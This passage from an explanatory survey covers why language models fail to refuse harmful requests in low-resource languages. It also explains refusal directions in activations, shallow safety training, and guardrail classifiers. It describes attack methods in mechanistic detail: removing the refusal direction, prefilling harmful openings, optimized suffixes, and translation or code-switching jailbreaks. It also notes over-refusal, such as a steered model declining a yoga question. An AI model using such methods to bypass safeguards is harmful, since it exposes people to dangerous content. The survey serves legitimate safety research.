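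The results for Llama 3 8B are clearer evidence that the method works. Qin and colleagues found that invalid answers were negligible outside the Qwen models' Swahili results, so most of Llama's 69.5% in Swahili was harmful content. Self-distillation reduced this figure to 4.1% without any training in Swahili. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 50.8%. It also cut the model's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 48% to 18%, while self-distillation left accuracy at 48%.

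Most of the gain came from showing the teacher the English request. On Llama 3 8B, self-distillation with equal weights for all tokens cut the average failure rate from 21.2% to 3.3%, and the weighting lowered it to 2.0%. When the researchers replaced the teacher's English request and instruction to reason with a ready-made refusal, the failure rate was 11.6% and accuracy on the knowledge test fell to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on reasons generalized better than training on good behaviour alone. Unlike self-distillation, steering internal activations along a refusal direction shared between languages slightly raised the average failure rate on both models.

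Two other judge models also found large improvements, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's labels. People checked 1,956 answers and agreed with those labels more than 97% of the time, but they read English machine translations, which can hide problems in the original text. The method only transfers refusals that a model already makes in English, so it can't help with a harm that the English training missed.

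### Harms that translated tests leave out

A test translated from English contains only the harms that its original writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues give an example from Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in Hausa, a major West African language. The model falsely recommended toxic local products as safe for people and produced culturally inappropriate content that could amplify hate speech.

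Refusal rates would not reveal such a failure. A person who asks whether a local product is safe has made an innocent request, and the right response is accurate advice. Giving it requires knowledge of the product and how people in the area use it. These examples of misbehaviour don't establish how common the problem is, but they point to a kind of test that translating English requests could never produce.

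Translation can also distort the harms a test does include. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine translation introduces grammatical errors, changes of meaning and content that makes little sense in the local culture. A threat that depends on an insult or a local stereotype may become harmless in translation, and a model that answers it would then wrongly fail the test. An innocent phrase may also become offensive. Judges face similar problems because people from different cultures disagree about which political or religious statements are harmful.

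Some researchers now start from local material. Lemofouet and colleagues list benchmarks for Kazakh, Indonesian and several South Asian languages, and a few for African ones. UbuntuGuard, from 2026, is the first African benchmark based on written safety policies. Another African benchmark tests refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Other groups have built multilingual guardrails that use local categories of harm.

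Adapting a model to a neglected language can make it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a new language weakened a model's safety training even though all the new examples were harmless. A local team that improves an open-weight model's Hausa could therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and would need to test its safety again.

### Which languages and models researchers test

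Both systematic reviews found that models are usually safest in English. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of low-resource languages and traced the gap mainly to pretraining. Safety training helps most in languages the model already handles well, so teaching it to refuse after pretraining can only partly make up for a lack of pretraining text in a language. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025 and found that smaller models fine-tuned for one language were often safer in that language than larger general-purpose models, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

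Research covers languages almost as unevenly as the models do. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted 111 languages in the test sets they reviewed, but many appeared only once. About 90% of the test sets included at least one language from the best-resourced of six classes, while fewer than 8% included any from the lowest class, whose languages have almost no digital text. Chinese, French and Italian were the most common languages other than English. Researchers therefore probably have the least evidence about the languages with the weakest protection.

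The methods have weaknesses too. Among the studies in that review:

- 62% relied entirely on automated evaluation, and 9% relied entirely on people
- 55% used language models as judges
- 44% tested almost only open-weight models
- 26% proposed a way to reduce the problem.

Automated judges may be less reliable in the languages under test. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic text, gives significantly different scores depending on the language. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check samples of their judge's labels in nine languages, but had no Swahili speaker. Translating answers into English before judging them avoids part of this problem but adds translation errors. Atil and colleagues found this approach less accurate in preliminary tests.

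These experiments rely heavily on small open-weight models, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is for most users of commercial products. Atil and colleagues tested four open-weight models and found that low-resource languages raised the rate of harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests by 22 to 39 percentage points. The increase was about 2 points for GPT-4o and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap on open-weight models still matters because local companies and public services can build on them cheaply, often without a separate guardrail.

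Commercial models had not become equally safe in every language. Under the same attack, Sonnet 4 scored 0% in English and 45% in Chinese. These experiments don't show whether a gap remains in 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, because the newest commercial model they tested was Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Finding out would require refusal rates for each language on both harmful and harmless requests, with invalid answers counted separately, and tests of long conversations as well as single messages.

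## What happens inside the model when refusal fails

Experiments with reworded and translated requests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. On an open-weight model, researchers can also record the numbers the model computes in between, change them and see whether it still refuses. This helps them distinguish a failure to detect that a request is harmful from a failure to refuse after detecting the harm, which look the same in the output.

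### A direction that controls refusal

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which it updates layer by layer to predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many researchers think that concepts such as truth or sentiment correspond to directions in that space.

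Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

They did this at every layer and for each formatting token between the user's message and the reply, then kept the r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

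Suppose a model's activation at each token had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4), and two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so one unit along it is (0.8, 0.6). The activation (6, 3) lies 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 units along this direction. The other harmful request lies 6.2 units along it, and the harmless ones 1.2 and 1.6.

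So far this is only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues subtracted from every activation the part that lies along it. In the example, (6, 3) becomes (0.72, −0.96), which lies 0 units along the direction. The models then answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before.

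The refusal direction also helps explain how machine-optimized suffixes work, though the evidence comes from one suffix tested on one small Qwen model. Adding the suffix to harmful requests lowered their activation along this direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Parts of the model that normally draw on the harmful words drew on the suffix instead.

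Even in these experiments, refusal did not depend entirely on one direction. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to 22.6% when it had its standard system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

### Several directions, and two separate steps

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by training them instead of taking the difference between average activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they rewarded a direction if adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them without changing answers to harmless requests. They found multi-dimensional cones, in which any mixture of several basic directions also controls refusal, as long as none of them is subtracted. They also found independent directions, which can be changed without affecting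 one another. The direction found by averaging is therefore one of many that control refusal, and a defence that monitors only that one could miss the rest.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for two separate signals. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the reply. Harmful requests clustered together at the earlier position whether or not the model refused them, while requests at the later position clustered by whether the model refused.

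The difference of averages at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so to tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

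A reader of the researchers' post about this work objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the term "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which may simply be to make words of refusal more likely. If so, what earlier work called the model's refusal mechanism is partly a mechanism for producing certain words.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harmfulness signal. A detector built on that signal in a Qwen2 model caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, while the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. This fits the results of training on trick questions, which mostly helped models act on harm they already recognized. *HARC*, a follow-up from 2026, fine-tunes models to link the two signals so that recognizing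 harm leads more reliably to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more uniform. This may be one reason training on one kind of harm carries over poorly to others. The model can refuse in the same way each time, but it has to recognize each kind of harm first.

### Safety training and the first few words

Chat models begin their refusals in few ways. On one set of harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B started 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly teaches these openings. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate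 fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

To measure how deep the training goes, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. They gave the chat model and its pretrained version the same request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then compared their predictions for the next token:

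D(k) = average KL divergence of the chat model's prediction for token k from the pretrained model's.

Suppose the only choices are to refuse or to comply. If the chat model gives refusal a 99% chance at the first token and the pretrained model gives it 5%, the divergence is 2.91. If the chances of refusal later in the answer are 6% and 5%, the divergence is about 0.001. In the real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

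Refusal's dependence on the first words of an answer helps explain several known weaknesses. Many machine-optimized suffixes are designed to make an agreeable opening more likely. An attacker who samples many answers may also get one that happens to start without a refusal. The dependence probably comes from the training data, because people who write example refusals refuse from the first word rather than starting a harmful answer and then stopping. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that training could penalize.

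Qi and colleagues therefore added examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The resulting model differed from the pretrained model further into the answer and was more robust to supplied openings, suffixes and changes in sampling settings. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow, but newer methods can go deeper. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence that stays high on safety data. This shows that training changed the later tokens, but not that it made them safe.

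#### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for their own purposes, such as tutoring high-school students. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on common sets of harmless instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models then refused harmful requests less reliably, though the damage was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it.

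The 2024 study suggests, more specifically, that refusal depends on the first few words of an answer, so a modest change in their probabilities could undo it. The study fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples and tracked the changes token by token. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens, and after six training steps the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless data probably shifts these tokens in the same direction, because helpful answers rarely begin with an apology. Penalizing large changes to the first tokens during later fine-tuning preserved more of the safety training.

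### Refusal and harm in 14 languages

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others, and researchers can look for the reason in the models' activations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
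|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
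| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

They then removed a refusal direction computed only from English requests, and compliance rose substantially in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked just as well, raising compliance to about 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance. The English direction cut Gemma's compliance rate to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

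If the same direction works in every language, something else must explain the gaps in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to requests in the same group and b the average distance to requests in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese.

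The score can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, better than in German, yet complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Another result supports the idea better. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups. When the researchers shifted these requests towards the ones the models had refused, the models refused nearly all of them.

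### Minionese: harm detected but not refused

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested more ways of altering a request and tried to find where each one breaks the chain from detection to refusal. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and wrote a harmless twin for each, with the same structure and similar length. They sorted 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data:

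- Tier 1: English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- Tier 2: Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- Tier 3: Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- Tier 4: Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese.

With four alterations, this made 55,440 prompts. The researchers ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use.

| Alteration | What changes | Attack success rates |
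|---|---|---|
| Translation | The whole request | Llama: about 8% in Tier 1, over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4 |
| Translationese | Repeated translation makes the wording less natural | Hindi on Llama: 48%, against 15% for plain translation |
| Transliteration | The alphabet | Korean and Hindi on Llama: 99%; Yoruba on Qwen and Aya: 0% |
| Code-switching | Only the words that make the request harmful | Llama: 85% in Zulu, 82% in Yoruba, 46% in Guaraní |

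All three models refused much less in Tier 3 than in Tier 2. Ifebi and colleagues classed each combination of language and alteration by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. Llama mostly refused in 75% of Tier 2 combinations but only 31% of Tier 3 combinations. Qwen fell from 88% to 50% and Aya from 75% to 31%. Few combinations fell between mostly refusing and mostly complying, which suggests that refusal switches on or off at a threshold.

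The exact rates call for caution because the judge counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, including harmless replies from a model that had misunderstood the question. This matters most for code-switching, where only the harmful words are in the unfamiliar language. Qwen's rate for Yoruba fell from 75% to 0% under transliteration, which is odd because Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so little beyond the accents should change. Rates also vary widely within tiers. Under plain translation, Hindi reached 15% on Llama, while Swahili, in the same tier, reached 96% on Qwen.

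Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using only the models' activations. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. In Tiers 1 to 3 the probes scored at least 85%, even in languages where the models usually complied. The activations therefore contained information about harm that did not lead to refusal. In Tier 4 the probes did worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu they scored close to 50% in the later layers.

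Ifebi and colleagues explain the Tier 3 failures geometrically. Suppose a harm signal has length 10 and the model refuses when an activation reaches 3 units along the refusal direction. A signal at 30° to that direction reaches 8.7 units, so the model refuses. An equally strong signal at 80° reaches only 1.7 units, so the model answers. In the real models, the harm signals of other languages were 40° to 65° from the English one in Tier 1 and nearly 90° from it in Tier 4. The researchers also fitted five refusal directions to each model and found that only the main one transferred between languages.

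When Ifebi and colleagues classified the failures layer by layer, most were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. They never found a strong harm signal alongside a suppressed refusal signal, which would suggest that the model detected the harm but didn't refuse. Zhao and colleagues reported that pattern for some English jailbreaks.

### A conflicting account from four African languages

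Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, asked how much of the English harm signal appears when someone makes a harmful request in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Twi. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests and also wrote versions that fit local culture. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, then calculated

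retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the English direction is (4, 3), as in the earlier example, and the difference in Twi is (1, −1), the retained share is (4 − 3) / 25, or 4%. The table gives the real figures for literal translations.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
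| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

A negative figure means harmful requests moved the activations slightly away from refusal. Every share was below 10% except the one for Swahili on Llama, and the culturally adapted requests gave similar results. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models have no language-independent representation of harm that covers these languages.

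Ifebi and colleagues describe the main refusal direction as intact and shared between languages, but receiving too little signal that a request is harmful. Oppong and colleagues emphasize that safety is specific to each language. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team measured. A probe trained on Swahili can find any difference between harmful and harmless Swahili requests, whereas the retained share counts only the part of that difference that points the same way as in English. A model could therefore do well on the probe and poorly on the retained share. Wang and colleagues' findings are compatible with both views, because a refusal direction can work when researchers add it by hand even if requests in Hausa hardly ever activate it.

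The two accounts conflict more directly over Swahili on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation between harmful and harmless Swahili requests along the main refusal direction in any model, while Oppong and colleagues found their best transfer with Swahili on Llama. The teams used different requests and computed the direction differently, and neither result settles the matter. They also disagree about why refusal fails in the weakest languages. Ifebi and colleagues think the harm signal itself collapses in Tier 4. Oppong and colleagues think the models often understand a request but don't connect it to refusal, and they cite a fluent, harmful Swahili answer from Mistral.

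#### Correlation, cause and model size

Both teams describe their evidence as correlational. A probe may detect information that the model never uses. It may also have learned to spot particular words, since a harmful request and its harmless counterpart must differ in wording. Poor tokenization can also distort the measurements, as Oppong and colleagues warn for Amharic. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

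In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested whether strengthening the harm signal restores refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They took harmful Indian-language requests that the model had answered and strengthened the harm signal at every step of the reply. The model then refused 65% of them (margin of error 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless requests. A random change of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. This is good evidence that a stronger harm signal can restore refusal, at least in this model. They partly checked their account on a second model of similar size but did not repeat this experiment there.

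Kompella and Mahajan found much closer agreement between languages than Ifebi and colleagues did, possibly because developers built Sarvam-30B for these languages. Model size may matter too. The other evidence on languages above comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which often understand rare languages poorly. Larger models may represent harm more consistently across languages, or they may understand more requests without refusing more of them.

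### Training on shared meaning

If refusal fails because the model doesn't connect its understanding of a Swahili request to what it learned about refusing in English, then making that connection should narrow the language gap. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on this idea in *LASA*. They first looked for the layer where activations group most by meaning and least by language. In seven models, that layer was 44% to 68% of the way through the network. In earlier and later layers, requests grouped mainly by language.

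At that layer they added a small classifier, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and trained it to label requests as harmful or harmless. They then trained the model to take the classifier's output into account when it replies, using KTO, a form of preference training that learns from answers marked as good or bad. KTO without the classifier is therefore a useful comparison. All the training data were in English, Chinese and Korean. The table gives attack success rates in two languages not used in training.

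| Test and language | Llama 3.1 8B, original | KTO only | LASA | Qwen2.5 7B, original | KTO only | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, Swahili | 46% | 19% | 8% | 56% | 57% | 13% |
| MultiJail, Bengali | 39% | 9% | 5% | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| HarmBench, Swahili | 58% | 25% | 16% | 86% | 73% | 25% |
| HarmBench, Bengali | 65% | 15% | 17% | 52% | 28% | 16% |

Llama's average across ten languages and both tests fell from 24.7% to 2.8%, compared with 4.4% for KTO alone. The average stayed around 4% in Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, and general abilities did not decline overall.

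When Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to Llama's last layer instead, the average was 8.0%, worse than with no classifier. Results improved as they moved it towards the layer of shared meaning. This is the strongest support for the diagnosis, because the classifier should work best there if the model represents harm in a form that languages share. The classifier also recognized harmful Swahili requests more accurately in models with better general knowledge in Swahili, up to a point.

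LASA's success doesn't prove what caused the original failure, because LASA gives the model a new harm signal, and a strong enough signal might help even if the failure had another cause. The method also depends on the harm being fairly explicit. When requests were written in emoji whose meaning the model had to work out, attacks succeeded 11% of the time against LASA and 4% of the time against another training method that doesn't use a classifier.

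The two accounts of low-resource languages predict different results for a harder test, in Yoruba and Zulu. A classifier that reads the harm signal should help little if the signal collapses in those languages, as Ifebi and colleagues believe, but it should help a lot if the models understand the requests and fail to connect them to refusal. Yang and colleagues tested neither language. Their only Tier 4 language was Javanese, and the published averages imply that Llama's rate in Javanese on MultiJail was already 2% or less after KTO alone, so LASA had almost no room to improve it.

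## Guardrail models around the chat model: why they were added and what tests show

A guardrail is usually a harm classifier that runs outside the chat model and doesn't have to be part of its training. Most guardrails are themselves language models, fine-tuned to label messages as safe or unsafe. A company can add a guardrail, replace it or make it stricter without changing the chat model.

### One request and its checks

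Suppose a user asks for help with a chemical weapon and presents the request as a scene from a novel. The input check first scores the message from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above some threshold, say 0.5, the user gets a standard refusal and the chat model never receives the message. If the disguise works and the score is only 0.3, the message goes to the chat model, which may still refuse because of its safety training. If the model starts to answer, an output check scores the text as it appears. An opening paragraph about a laboratory might score 0.1, but when the text turns to quantities and procedures, the score passes 0.5 and the system cuts off the answer.

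*SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines a successful jailbreak as an attack that gets past every check and still produces a harmful answer, and distinguishes it from an attack that merely passes the guardrail. Some tests of guardrails report only the share of attacks that pass, which can be high even if few succeed, because the chat model may refuse what the guardrail lets through.

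### How developers build guardrails

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on requests and answers labelled by Meta's red team. The labels used six risk categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard receives the conversation, a description of the categories, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chat model's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the category. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so each company can set its own threshold.

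Because the list of categories is part of Llama Guard's input, a company can substitute its own. Inan and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's categories on a moderation test from OpenAI. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that catches every harmful message without false alarms. Llama Guard scored 0.847, close to the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation tool, and adding a few examples per category raised its score to 0.872. Its training examples still came mainly from the original six categories.

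Anthropic's method replaces most of the hand labelling with generated examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, which is separate from the document of values used in Claude's own training. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids advice on acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Further steps translate them, paraphrase them or turn them into jailbreaks, so the training data contain each harm in many forms. The permitted examples matter because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were harmful could learn to block chemistry in general.

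The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Its training minimizes

λ × (next-token loss) + the sum over k of B(y, p_k),

where y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens that the full answer will be harmful. The penalty B is −log p_k for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. The next-token loss is the ordinary pretraining objective, which the researchers keep to steady the training, and λ sets its weight.

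#### Checking the question and answer together

The 2025 output classifier received the answer without the question, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the question. In the paper's implementation, it needed about 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers.

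To save computing, the developers run a lightweight check on all traffic and a better one only on what the first check flags. If the first check uses a third as much computing as the second and flags 10% of traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computing needed to run the second check on everything. A false alarm from the first check uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user, so the developers can make the first check very sensitive.

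The final version uses an even cheaper first check, a linear probe on the chat model's own activations. After each token it calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

where a is the list of activations from all layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe works much like the harmfulness directions that researchers found in open-weight models. Since the chat model computes the activations anyway, the added cost is tiny. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

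Training such a probe raises a problem. Two answers may share a harmless opening although only one of them goes on to describe a weapon. If every token counts equally, training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, because the same words appear with both labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token by

w_t = e^(z_t / τ) / (sum of e^(z / τ) over all tokens),

where z is the value of w · a + b averaged over 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and values of −3, −3 and 3, the third token gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, however, gets a heavy weight and a large penalty. This suits a system in which a single alarm ends the reply.

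#### Supplying the policy with each message

A conventional classifier has to infer the policy behind its labels from examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight guardrail models that instead take any written policy as input, along with the text to check. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how they reason about the policy before giving a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could use one to find posts about cheating. OpenAI followed up in March 2026 with ready-made policies for protecting teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

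This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message takes too much time and computing power for some platforms. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger model an accuracy of 46.3% when several policies applied at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version. An answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right for every policy, so these scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score 47%.

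### Why developers added a separate model

Developers can update guardrails to catch new phrasings without retraining the chat model. Anthropic had tried training chat models on successful attacks, but Sharma and colleagues found that the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. They therefore explored classifiers, for which they could generate new training data whenever they noticed a weakness, without changing how Anthropic fine-tuned the chat model. Retraining a chat model to fix one jailbreak can also change its behaviour on unrelated requests, while a new guardrail changes only what the system blocks.

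A guardrail can also be strict about one kind of harm that safety training covers poorly. Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where one successful jailbreak could be disastrous. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select messages about biology or self-harm, then sends them to an internal reasoning guardrail called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's policy "in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier". The company often starts a new product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. To cover a new harm this way, developers still have to notice and describe it, but they don't have to collect thousands of examples first.

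The same guardrail can be used with many chat models, which could help with uneven protection across languages. For example, if fine-tuning in Hausa has weakened a model's refusals, the team could add a separate guardrail that works in Hausa, because fine-tuning the chat model doesn't change the guardrail. A probe is harder to reuse because it is trained on one particular model's activations.

Finally, a guardrail may catch phrasings that get past the chat model. OpenAI writes that it believes in "defense in depth" for safety. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. How much a guardrail adds depends on how often it and the chat model fail on the same request.

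### How much a second layer adds

The chance that an attack gets past both layers is

P(model fails) × P(guardrail misses, given that the model fails).

Suppose the chat model fails on 10% of attacks and the guardrail misses 5% of all attacks. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get through both. But the attacks that get past the model may be unusually well disguised, and the guardrail may miss 40% of those. Then 4% get through, eight times as many, even though each layer's failure rate when tested alone is unchanged.

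*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. The WildGuard model is an open guardrail with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 87,000 examples covering 13 risk categories. The paper tests it and several other guardrails around Tulu 2, a small open-weight chat model, and around a version of Tulu 2 with extra safety training. Each system received 2,000 jailbreaks and 250 harmless requests written in a similar style.

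| Guardrail | Attacks that succeed, original model | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeed, safety-trained model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, strict version | 12.4% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.8% |

WildGuard let through about 3% of the attacks that beat the original model, but about 30% of those that beat the safety-trained one. If WildGuard's failures had been independent of the safety-trained model's, the attack success rate would have been about 0.07%, a tenth of the actual 0.7%. That 0.7% is only about 14 attacks, but the difference between 3% and 30% is too large to be chance.

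Adding WildGuard to the safety-trained model was still worthwhile, as it blocked more than two thirds of the jailbreaks that safety training missed while raising the refusal rate by only half a percentage point. Safety training and WildGuard did almost equally well alone on this test, and the combination did better than either. However, WildGuard was trained on jailbreaks generated by the same method as those in the test, so these results probably overstate how well it works.

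### Why most alarms can be false

A guardrail that checks ordinary traffic has to find a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It would also flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it flags would be harmful.

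Restricting a guardrail to one topic can reduce false alarms. If a first check selects the 1% of traffic that concerns biology, and all 100 harmful requests are in that 1%, the guardrail checks only 10,000 requests. At the same error rates, it again catches 95 harmful requests but flags only about 50 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the requests it flags are harmful. In practice the error rates won't stay the same, because a harmless question about viruses resembles a harmful one more than a cake recipe does. With a false positive rate of 5% on biology, only about 16% of the flagged requests would be harmful. The false alarms would also mostly affect biologists and students, a problem that led Anthropic to loosen Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in 2026.

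### Constitutional Classifiers under test

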